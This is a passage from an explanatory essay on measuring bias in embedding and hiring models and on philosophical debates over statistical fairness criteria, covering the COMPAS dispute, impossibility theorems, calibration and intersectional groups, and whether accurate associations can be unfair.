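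*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten instruments to ten frontier models. The instruments detected bias but ranked the models differently, so even for newer models, the choice of measure still affects which ones are judged more biased.

### Embedding models for hiring

Yadav's 2026 audit of embedding models for matching people to jobs shows that bias scores can look comparable across models when they aren't. A higher average similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same profession counts as less bias. LaBSE, a multilingual model from Google, scored 0.383, while E5-Base, from a different model family, scored 0.776. Taken at face value, these scores would mean LaBSE is far more biased.

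However, the score has no baseline. In an invented example, a man's biography has an average similarity of 0.40 to other men's and 0.38 to women's in one model, and 0.80 and 0.70 in another. The second model gets the better score, 0.70 against 0.38, because its vectors are closer together overall, even though it separates men from women more. Yadav therefore warns against comparing the raw scores of LaBSE and E5, and instead compares each retrained model with an E5 model.

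Even comparisons within the same family depended on how the vectors were processed. Retraining E5-Base with knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's output, lowered the score to 0.599, and the similarity fell in all 28 professions. Retraining it to classify pairs of documents as relevant or irrelevant made no significant difference. But when Yadav subtracted the average vector from every vector, or removed the directions with the most variation, the effect of distillation became unstable and sometimes reversed.

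Yadav still concludes that distillation increases bias, because a second test supported that conclusion. On StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the distilled E5-Base model leaned toward stereotypes about professions by 0.0129 (p = 0.0004), while the original showed no significant lean. The results for other groups are less consistent. For race, the original leaned toward stereotypes but the distilled model didn't. For gender, the distilled model's lean was significant and the classification model's wasn't, although the classification model's estimate was slightly larger (0.0142 against 0.0132). This evidence would favor the classification model mainly for someone concerned about stereotypes of professions.

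Measures of a tool's decisions can conflict too. In one set of results, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* compares recruitment tools built on OpenAI's small and large embedding models. The tool with the small model was fairer by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.028 against 0.048 for the large model, but its gap in recall between the two groups was more than twice as large, at 0.252 against 0.111.

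### Three causes of disagreement

Two measures can rank models differently because of noise, or because they use different scales or measure different concepts. More than one of these causes may affect the same comparison.

Because of noise, the same measure could have ranked the models differently with different words, prompts, documents or training runs. Someone choosing between two models needs a confidence interval for the difference between them, calculated from independent observations. An early version of Yadav's audit wrongly treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although they came from only a few thousand people. As a result, a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity got a p-value of practically zero. If a properly calculated interval includes zero, neither model has been shown to be less biased, and the buyer can collect more data or choose based on accuracy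 and cost.

Noise also limits how well two measures can agree. A measure's reliability is roughly the correlation between its results when someone repeats it with equally good materials. The expected correlation between two measures is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Two tests that measure exactly the same thing would correlate at only about 0.63 if their reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8. Researchers should therefore check how consistent each test's results are before concluding from a low correlation that the tests measure different things.

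Different scales produce disagreements that more data won't remove. Longer vectors raise RND, and crowded vectors raise the average similarity in Yadav's audit, however many words or biographies the researcher adds. A buyer can test for this by rescaling or recentring both models' vectors and checking whether the order changes. If it does, the raw scores aren't enough to choose between the models. It helps to compare each score with a baseline from the same model, such as the similarity among men's biographies and among women's. Better still, the hospital can run both models on the same applicants and compare the percentages of men and women each one shortlists, because percentages are comparable across models.

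Two measures can give different results because each correctly measures a different concept. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on stereotypes from Nepal. How much a model agreed with a stereotype when asked was weakly and often negatively related to how much the stereotype appeared in its writing. A company has more reason to look at the agreement score if it is building a tool that judges statements, and at the generated text if it is building a writing assistant.

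*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) measures how much recruitment search results change with the gendered form of a word and, separately, whether the changes favour one gender. A model that reshuffles candidates at random would do badly on the first measure and well on the second, while one that always moves men up by a single place would do the opposite. Among the current models tested, Qwen3 had some of the smallest changes in rank, while BGE-m3 had a stronger lean towards one gender in German. A model's size did not reliably predict how robust it was.

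If two measures still disagree after the hospital has accounted for noise and scale, averaging their rankings won't help, because the average doesn't correspond to any particular harm. Suppose one model gives men and women equal chances overall but changes its shortlist whenever a job title changes from "steward" to "stewardess", while the other keeps the same shortlist but slightly favours men. The hospital has to decide which is worse for its applicants, because neither bias score measures that.

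## Is a system unfair because it breaks a statistical criterion?

The best-known dispute over statistical criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. It scores each defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, using criminal records and answers to questions about work, housing, family and friends. None of the questions is about race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests and concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

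Their evidence was a difference in error rates, which Lippert-Rasmussen reports in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of black defendants low-risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants. ("Reoffend" here means being arrested again, which is all the records show.) The mistakes therefore tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones.

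Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp added that the scores were calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because they divided by different totals. ProPublica started with everyone who had no new arrest and counted the high-risk labels. The defenders started with everyone who had a given score and counted the new arrests. These calculations are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy at one point defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have a trait, when it should be a share of the people who lack it.

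### Why the criteria conflict

An identity due to Alexandra Chouldechova shows why COMPAS could not have passed both kinds of test. Take a group with base rate p, and let t be the tool's true positive rate (its recall) and v its precision. True positives then make up p × t of the whole group. For each true positive there are (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false positives by 1 − p, the share of the group without the property, gives the false positive rate:

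f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in two groups, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Then

- group A: f = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2
- group B: f = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

With 100 people in each group, the tool wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who lack the property, and 4 of the 80 in group B. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a person who lacks the property is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. The earlier screening example had the same base rates, but its error rates were equal across groups and its precision was not.

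The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A less familiar exception to the formula is a tool that never produces a false positive. Its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group, even if it misses some real cases. A court could hardly rely on this exception, because it would have to release nearly everyone it had any doubt about.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. They considered three requirements:

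1. The scores are calibrated within groups.
2. People who turn out positive have the same average score in each group.
3. People who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

No set of scores meets all three unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If positive cases average x and negative cases average y, then

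p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, so p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, and so is the base rate. The division fails only when x is 1, and then y must be 0, which is perfect prediction. With x = 0.8 and base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, y is 0.2 and 0.05 respectively, the same figures as before.

These results hold for any predictions, including a judge's hunches. Some legal scholars and statisticians concluded that race neutrality is therefore unattainable, but this follows only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. Philosophers have since argued about whether fairness requires any of them.

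### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that at most one of eleven statistical criteria from the literature is necessary for fairness. He looks for a prediction method that is obviously fair but breaks them, because a criterion that a fair method breaks can't be necessary.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the method uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better with the information available, and a person's room plays no part in the prediction.

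Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply. Then 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other statistics are not:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
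| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Correct share of heads predictions | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Correct share of tails predictions | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

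Each row shows a violation of one of the eleven criteria. The method satisfies only calibration within groups, since 75% of people with a score of 0.75 get heads in either room. The gaps arise because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while all the coins in room B have close to a 50% chance of heads, so it would be odd to say that the method wronged the people in room B.

Hedden argues that attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions wouldn't make the method unfair to either room. This is his reply to the objection that nothing can be unfair here because nothing is at stake. He also offers a version without coins, in which a system predicts loan defaults from people's records and its score is each person's actual probability of default. The borrowers are then sorted into two rooms at random. The system may break the same ten criteria, but it isn't unfair to anyone because of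 their room, even though society may have been unfair to some of these borrowers long before they applied.

He argues for keeping calibration because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities in different groups, though he says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. It isn't sufficient, because a system can be calibrated by giving everyone their group's base rate, as Stewart (2022) points out in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*. With the base rates from the screening example, every applicant from group A would score 0.5 and every applicant from group B would score 0.2, whatever their CVs contained.

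### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi accept the coin argument but deny that it has much to do with machine learning. They distinguish predictions based on data about one individual from predictions based on data about many (Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin alone a thousand times, but we can't run repeated trials on a defendant, so a system like COMPAS has to rely on what happened to other people with similar records. Statistical criteria might still be necessary for predictions of that kind.

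Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, are sympathetic to a related objection. The coins are labeled with objective chances, but no court knows the objective chance that a defendant will reoffend, if there is such a thing. Nielsen and Stewart suspect that this makes the coins different in kind from the cases equalized odds is supposed to govern.

The difference could matter morally because the mistakes have different causes. In room B, the predictor makes more mistakes because the coins are unpredictable. A system trained mostly on white defendants might make more mistakes about black defendants because it has learned less about them, and its developers could have collected more data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without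 unreasonably harming its predictions for others. The coin method passes this test because it can't be improved.

The objection narrows Hedden's conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite, since Hertweck says only that the criteria *could* be necessary for some systems. To show that equalized odds is necessary for machine learning, someone would have to explain why fairness requires equal error rates when a system learns from other people's records, even if the remaining gap is unavoidable. Hedden's loan example is closer to real systems, but it still assumes that each score is the borrower's true probability, an assumption his critics reject.

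### A broken criterion as evidence

A statistical criterion can help detect unfairness even if fairness doesn't require meeting it. Similarly, a fever is useful evidence of infection, even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Hedden says that violations of the ten criteria may be evidence that a system relies on race or on a stand-in for it. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

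His own example suggests that the evidence can be strong. If thousands of people went to the two rooms at random, each room would almost certainly have a similar mix of coins, and the error rates would be nearly equal. A gap of more than 20 percentage points, like the one in COMPAS, would need an explanation. For racial groups, the explanation might be a biased tool, biased arrests, or a real difference in how risk is distributed, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

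Deborah Hellman argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives can be evidence of unfairness. Any cut-off between "high risk" and "low risk" reflects a judgement about whether it is worse to jail someone harmless or release someone dangerous. Fairness requires making the same judgement for black and white defendants. When the ratio differs between groups, someone may have valued one group's liberty less. In the COMPAS figures, the false positive rate for black defendants is 1.6 times their false negative rate, while for white defendants it is half their false negative rate.

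However, the ratio can also differ between groups when the two mistakes count equally for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the ratio depends partly on the base rate, which is why Hellman treats a difference as suggestive rather than unfair in itself. In the screening example, the error rates were the same in both groups, but the tool made 10 mistakes of each kind in group A, and 16 false positives and 4 false negatives in group B. In the coin example, the ratio of the rates was 3 in one room and 1 in the other, although the cut-off and base rate were the same. A group with more people above the cut-off will tend to have more false positives and fewer false negatives, so the COMPAS ratios are what we would expect from a single cut-off if black defendants' scores were higher overall. These ratios are a reason to investigate how the company and the courts arrived at those scores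 and that cut-off.

Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. Developers often treat a criterion as necessary for fairness when they audit a system, and as sufficient when they train a system to satisfy it. Fleisher thinks both are mistakes. Passing or failing a test can be evidence about whether a system is fair, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task and on what people know about the circumstances.

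Passing a criterion can also be weak evidence. Fleisher notes that when developers aim for accuracy, ordinary machine learning often produces scores calibrated by group as a by-product. If fair and unfair systems both tend to pass, passing does little to distinguish them. Northpointe's defence would therefore be more reassuring if calibration were harder to achieve.

### Does calibration make scores mean the same thing?

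Supporters of calibration usually say it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it doesn't, because everyone belongs to many groups at once.

In her example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. They fall into eight groups of equal size, and the table gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

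| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the black people and 80% of the white people who score 8 have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, because the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman of 20, scores 8. Her chance of having the outcome is 80% if we group her with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if we group her with women, and 70% if we group her with white women of 20.

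Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is hard to justify treating any one group's frequency as that person's own probability. According to Hu, people who say that calibration by race fixes the meaning of Emily's score have assumed, without argument, that race is the right group for her and for everyone else. If they had a general method for finding the right group for each person, they could look up that group's frequency and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

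A defender could make a more modest claim, that once a judge knows the score, learning a defendant's race should not change the judge's estimate. That is true in Hu's example as long as the judge knows nothing else. But 70% of the black women and 65% of the white women have the outcome, so race becomes informative again once the judge knows the defendant's sex, as judges generally do.

Hu also rejects Hedden's idea that miscalibration by race amounts to treating people differently because of their race. If a judge acts on Emily's score alone, no statistic can show whether the judge has treated her as a woman, as a white person or as a 20-year-old. This objection seems less convincing than the first. If a score regularly overstates the risk of black defendants, it is natural to say that they are worse off because they are black, even if the computer had no record of their race. But the statistic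 alone wouldn't establish that explanation, and Hu is right that someone would have to look at how the scores were produced.

She argues against the most popular reason for giving calibration priority over the other criteria, but she doesn't claim to have refuted calibration altogether, and she leaves open whether there is a better reason. She adds that the same problem affects any criterion used to draw conclusions about individuals from group statistics.

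### Groups that overlap

Stewart shows how scores can be calibrated for two ways of dividing people and still fail where the divisions cross. He imagines seven people. One, a white man, has a score of 0 and lacks the property. The other six all score 2/3:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 of 2 has the property | 1 of 1 has it |
| Women | 1 of 1 has it | 1 of 2 has it |

Two thirds of the men with this score have the property, and so do two thirds of the women, of the black people and of the white people. An auditor who checked race and then sex would find nothing wrong. Yet the score is too low for the black woman, and too high on average for black men and white women. If the property is being good at a job, the black woman has been underrated. (If it is reoffending, she has been lucky.)

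Stewart connects this with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, the case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used when she introduced the term "intersectionality". General Motors hired no black women before 1964, and the black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later round of layoffs based on seniority. Five black women sued. The district court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination but not the combination, and it noted that the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white.

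One remedy is to require calibration within each combination of race and sex, which also guarantees calibration by race and by sex. Age, disability and other divisions that might matter can be added, but only up to a point. Stewart proves that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. A single person counts as a group, and that person either has the property or lacks it, so the only calibrated scores are 1 and 0. Requiring only approximate calibration helps very little, since scores within 0.05 of calibration for every group must also be within 0.05 of the truth for every person.

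Equalized odds has a similar limit. It holds for every group only if everyone with the property has one score and everyone without it has one score. Such a system either completely separates people with the property from people without it or gives everyone the same score.

Requiring fairness for every conceivable group is excessive. A system doesn't need to be calibrated for people with even house numbers, for example. Stewart replies that choosing a short list of groups doesn't always help, because in some small populations only a perfect predictor is calibrated by both race and sex. He adds that the groups that matter can change. His examples use very small populations, and in a court with thousands of defendants, the more common problem is probably that some combinations of groups have too few people to check. Still, his argument undermines companies' claims that an audit by race, such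 as Northpointe's, shows a system is unbiased. ProPublica found a similar gap in COMPAS error rates between women and men, to the disadvantage of women.

### What would calibration mean for hiring?

Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether people care about calibration when no computer is involved. He imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee reads the applications without any gender bias. It has a 90% chance of judging each applicant correctly, whatever their gender and whether or not they are qualified.

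| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test employers by sending them identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass, since changing the name would never change its verdict. Yet its verdict of "qualified" is far more reliable for men, so in the terms of the COMPAS debate it isn't calibrated. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that anyone would call the committee unfair to men for that reason. If a lack of calibration isn't unfair in hiring, and sentencing is no different in this respect, then it isn't unfair in sentencing either.

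He considers three possible differences. A computer might have made one decision and people the other, but if a computer gave exactly the committee's verdicts, it would be strange to call only the computer unfair. Punishment harms people while a job benefits them, but some jobs turn out badly, and that doesn't change how an employer ought to choose. Courts belong to the state, but people would judge a public employer's hiring the same way as a private one's.

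Lippert-Rasmussen also uses an argument by the philosopher Robert Long against Long himself. Long says that a black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labels high-risk can't complain about the unequal false positive rates, because a white defendant with the same record would have had the same score. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that, by the same reasoning, an unqualified man can't complain about the committee's lack of calibration, because he would have had the same 10% chance of getting past the committee if he were a woman.

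Hedden can reply to the hiring case as it stands. The groups differ in precision, and equal precision is one of the ten criteria he already rejects. Calibration within groups doesn't apply here, because it is a criterion for scores that are meant to be probabilities, and "qualified" isn't a probability.

But the example becomes harder for Hedden if the committee has to give probabilities. If its only evidence is its verdict and the applicant's gender, then to be calibrated within each group, it would have to give a man it judged qualified a score of 0.84 and a woman it judged qualified 0.27, even if their applications were identical. Hedden discusses a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the chance of heads is 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B. Calibration then requires scoring people by their room. He thinks this may be a real dilemma, and if he had to give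 something up, he would give up the rule against using group membership. That is easy to accept for rooms, but in the hiring case it means giving a qualified woman a lower score because employers discriminated against other women. Better evidence about each applicant would shrink the gap between the scores, but an employer can't always get it.

Lippert-Rasmussen's conclusion applies only when a lack of calibration reflects different base rates. If men and women were equally qualified on average, a similar gap in reliability would be good evidence of prejudice. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a later version of the argument, he adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness.

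### A weaker replacement

Nielsen and Stewart assume that equalized odds is necessary for fairness and ask how much of calibration can be kept alongside it. They propose a criterion called Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a risk score above 0.25, the predictor fails. Calibrated scores always pass because their average equals the base rate.

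Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. The screening example satisfies both, because each group's base rate lies between 0 (the score for rejection) and 1 (the score for a place on the shortlist).

Spanning is easy to satisfy. Any yes-or-no tool passes if it accepts at least one person and rejects at least one person in each group. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge this, but argue that it is hard to cheat on both Spanning and equal error rates, since guaranteeing equal error rates with scores of 0 and 1 requires knowing who has the property. That is true of an exact guarantee, but tossing a fair coin for each applicant would come very close to equal error rates in large groups, because it would accept about half of the suitable people and half of the unsuitable people in each. Nielsen and Stewart don't claim that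 the two criteria are sufficient, and the coin toss illustrates why they aren't.

Spanning is most useful for detecting a system that overrates or underrates every member of a group. Whether anyone needs it to replace calibration depends on whether equalized odds is necessary for fairness, which Hedden questions with his coin example.

### Predictions and decisions

Some of these disagreements are about predictions and others are about how people use them. Calibration is a property of the scores, but a false positive rate, in the usual sense, requires a cut-off. ProPublica, for example, counted any score above 5 as high-risk. Hedden and Hu disagree about what a fair score would be, and Viganò and colleagues dispute which kinds of prediction Hedden's argument covers. Hellman's argument about the relative seriousness of two mistakes is mainly about the decision about where to put the cut-off.

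A court could therefore keep calibrated scores and use different cut-offs for black and white defendants to bring the error rates closer together. The law professor Aziz Huq has suggested different thresholds for less serious, non-violent crimes. But the court would then treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race. Different cut-offs also wouldn't remove the conflict entirely, because the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan concerns average scores and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

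The same mistake can harm or benefit someone, depending on how the score is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical case in which courts use COMPAS to choose people for helpful services instead of prison. Black defendants would still have more false positives, but they would be getting more help than their later records seemed to call for. It would be hard to call that unfair to them, even though the scores would be the same.

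Loi and Heitz (2021) compare two cases in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* and conclude that the answer depends on who uses the scores and how. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which requires, among other things, that a practice makes one social group worse off than another.

In the first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation system whose scores are calibrated for women but not for men. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth -1, and not watching is worth 0, so each should watch whenever the chance of enjoyment is above 0.5. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high for films with a true chance between 0.3 and 0.5. He will watch those films and dislike most of them, and his average gain falls to 0.21. If this happens to men in general, the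 system discriminates against them.

Equal error rates wouldn't protect Bob, because men and women could choose the same number of films they should have skipped and still lose different amounts. A film with a true chance of 0.1 leaves the viewer 0.8 worse off on average, compared with only 0.2 for a film with a true chance of 0.4. Miscalibration is harmless here only if it never moves a score across 0.5, which is unlikely.

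In the second case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The cut-offs for the label differ between men and women so that the error rates are equal. The labels aren't calibrated, since "high risk" is more often right for one sex than for the other. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. Men and women who would not reoffend then face the same expected harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that there is no discrimination.

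This conclusion depends on the denominator, as the original COMPAS dispute did. Suppose 50% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly refuses parole to 20% of those who would not. That is 10 of every 100 men and 16 of every 100 women. Harm is equal among people who would not reoffend, but higher for women when averaged over everyone who comes before the judge. Loi and Heitz can reasonably reply that only people who would not reoffend have a complaint, but their argument then depends on that moral claim. They do say that other ways of counting harm might lead to other requirements. Their film example is stronger, and it is enough to show that calibration sometimes matters because of its effects on people, not just because it makes beliefs accurate.

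Decisions can also be unfair when nothing is wrong with the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a study by Albright of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation not to require cash bail if the defendant was black. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't solve that problem.

Hedden thinks people often try to fix the prediction when they should change something else. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate risk score and change its bail rules, or a government could address the conditions that make the base rates differ. He recognises that this isn't always possible, since a company that sells risk scores can't rewrite the bail laws and a county can't reform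 the national tax system. When nobody can or will make the other changes, he accepts that there can be good reason to alter or stop using a fair predictor because of what it does to people who are already disadvantaged.

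## Is an association unfair if it is accurate?

The statistical criteria apply to predictions and decisions about people, so they don't cover the link between "nurse" and "she" in an embedding, which isn't a prediction about anyone. That link may still be unfair, even in a country where nine nurses in ten are women and it seems to reflect a fact.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper that introduced WEAT, sorted associations into morally neutral, problematic and "veridical", or true to the facts. The scores for all of them start from the same subtraction, a word's average similarity to list A minus its average similarity to list B:

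| Word | List A | List B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | pleasant words | unpleasant words | neutral |
| Emily | pleasant words | unpleasant words | problematic |
| nurse | female words | male words | veridical |

The size of the score doesn't separate them either. WEAT gives an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects, and the same for the names from a hiring experiment. In that experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview.

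Someone therefore has to label each association "problematic" or "veridical", and people disagree about which label applies. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that their vectors reproduce the stigma attached to mental illness as compared with physical illness. They ask whether this is a prejudice, and who should decide. An association can also be both, because "problematic" is a moral judgement and "veridical" a factual one.

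### Accurate about what?

The best evidence for accuracy is the correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's vector is associated with women and the percentage of women who do the job. Garg and colleagues made similar comparisons with American census data in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), and concluded that embeddings reliably capture the stereotypes of a period and how they change. But a correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can be high even if the vectors exaggerate the differences between occupations. For example, if women hold 40%, 50% and 60% of the jobs in three occupations, and the vectors imply 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation is 1.

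Text does seem to exaggerate some associations. Garg and colleagues found more bias in the language of Google News than occupation data alone can explain. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme as evidence that text greatly overstates the link between women and typically female occupations. They add that people mention heads more often than kidneys, even though kidneys aren't rare. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, describe a study by Touileb and colleagues in which language models treated occupations with a gender-balanced workforce in Norway as dominated by men.

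The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. For example, the phrase "male nurse" is common because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unusual. Training then adds further distortions. In the comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues, the vector for "nurse" was much more strongly associated with women than expected from the text.

A program can also exaggerate an association when it has to choose a single word. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating into English must pick one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried 50 occupations in Google Translate, which produced "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter. The gender association of the word vectors predicted the choice almost perfectly. If a program always picks the likelier pronoun, it will use "she" every time for an occupation that is 60% female, even if its vectors are exactly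 right.

Whether an association is accurate also depends on whose language the training text contains. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) discusses an argument by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia underrepresent marginalised people, so models trained on them don't reflect the world. Yoav Goldberg replied that reflecting language as people use it in the training text is an equally valid aim. Both can be right, since a model may accurately reflect how Reddit users write but not how other people do.

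Anyone who defends an association as accurate needs to say what it is accurate about. For many occupations, the direction of the gender association matches the workforce, but it is doubtful that the size does. The association between European-American names and pleasantness can be accurate only about the attitudes of the people who wrote the training text, because there is no fact about which names are more pleasant.

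### Knowledge and its use

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues hold that if an association is accurate about the workforce in every respect, it is information, and only its use can be unfair. In their words, "eliminating bias is eliminating information". For example, a program that judges job applicants shouldn't use gender stereotypes about occupations, but a program that reads old job adverts to work out whether men or women did the work needs those stereotypes.

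They describe an AI system as perception followed by action. Debiasing the vectors changes the perception, whereas people can keep their implicit associations and still learn to act fairly. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan likewise proposes leaving the representation alone and building a separate component to control how the system acts on it.

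Their further claim that "bias is meaning" is harder to accept. Hal Daumé, a language-processing researcher, objected in a comment on the post that maleness may be correlated with the word "doctor" but isn't part of its meaning. Bryson replied that a term's meaning consists of the expectations people have about its use, though she conceded that equating all bias with meaning might go too far. If we define meaning as Bryson does, removing an association changes meaning by definition, but we still don't know whether the change does any damage. In the earlier LEACE experiment, erasing linear information about gender from biographies lowered accuracy in predicting people's professions by only two percentage points.

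Perception and action also can't always be separated. If a hospital ranks CVs directly by cosine similarity, the vectors determine the action, and no later step can correct it unless the hospital adds one.

An accurate association also supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply for nursing jobs, and half of each group would be good at the work. Then 45 of the 50 good applicants are women, so the association between good nurses and women is strong and accurate. But a man who applies is as likely to be good as a woman who applies. The share of good applicants who are women is 90%, while the share of women applicants who are good is 50%. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of share, because cos(nurse, she) equals cos(she, nurse). A hospital that ranked women higher because of this association would be misjudging the male applicants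 as well as treating them unfairly.

Deery and Bailey give an example of an association overriding better evidence. They used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and then back into English. The second sentence became "She is a nurse". The text had already specified the nurse's gender, so an accurate statistic about nurses did not justify the error.

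In both examples, better reasoning would also be fairer. Cases are harder when group membership really is good evidence about a person.

### Can a true generalisation wrong someone?

The philosopher Rima Basu, whom Deery and Bailey quote, considers someone who assumes from a person's skin colour that they are a member of staff. This seems morally wrong. Yet in a place with a history of discrimination, skin colour may be a very good indicator of who works there, and ignoring it would risk inaccurate beliefs. Some philosophers regard this conflict between morality and accuracy as tragic and without a solution.

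Accuracy doesn't settle whether an association is unfair, because the mistakes can all fall on the same people. Suppose 50 black people are at a club, of whom 45 are staff and five are members. A guest who assumes that each of them is staff is right 90% of the time, but every mistake is about one of the five members. If 20 guests make this assumption about all 50, the five members experience 100 mistakes between them in an evening, while white members experience none.

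One response is moral encroachment, the view that the moral risks of a judgement affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. A probability of 90% may be enough to believe that it will rain but not enough to believe that a stranger is a waiter. If so, the guest's belief was never justified, and morality and evidence did not conflict. Marley objects in the thesis *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?* that most of these theories treat the statistics as good evidence without examining their reliability. That omission is serious when the statistics come from text, where associations are exaggerated. It matters less in Basu's example, where the statistic is stipulated to be reliable and the guest's assumption still seems wrong.

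Jessie Munton argues in *Beyond accuracy* that an accurate generalisation can itself be flawed. She distinguishes whether a statistic is accurate from whether it is projectable, meaning that people can legitimately extend it to unobserved cases. Someone may know that 90% of nurses are women but wrongly expect, without quite noticing, that the figure would stay the same in another country or after a rise in pay. Munton finds this flaw in harmless generalisations too, but thinks it helps to explain why generalisations about social groups cause concern.

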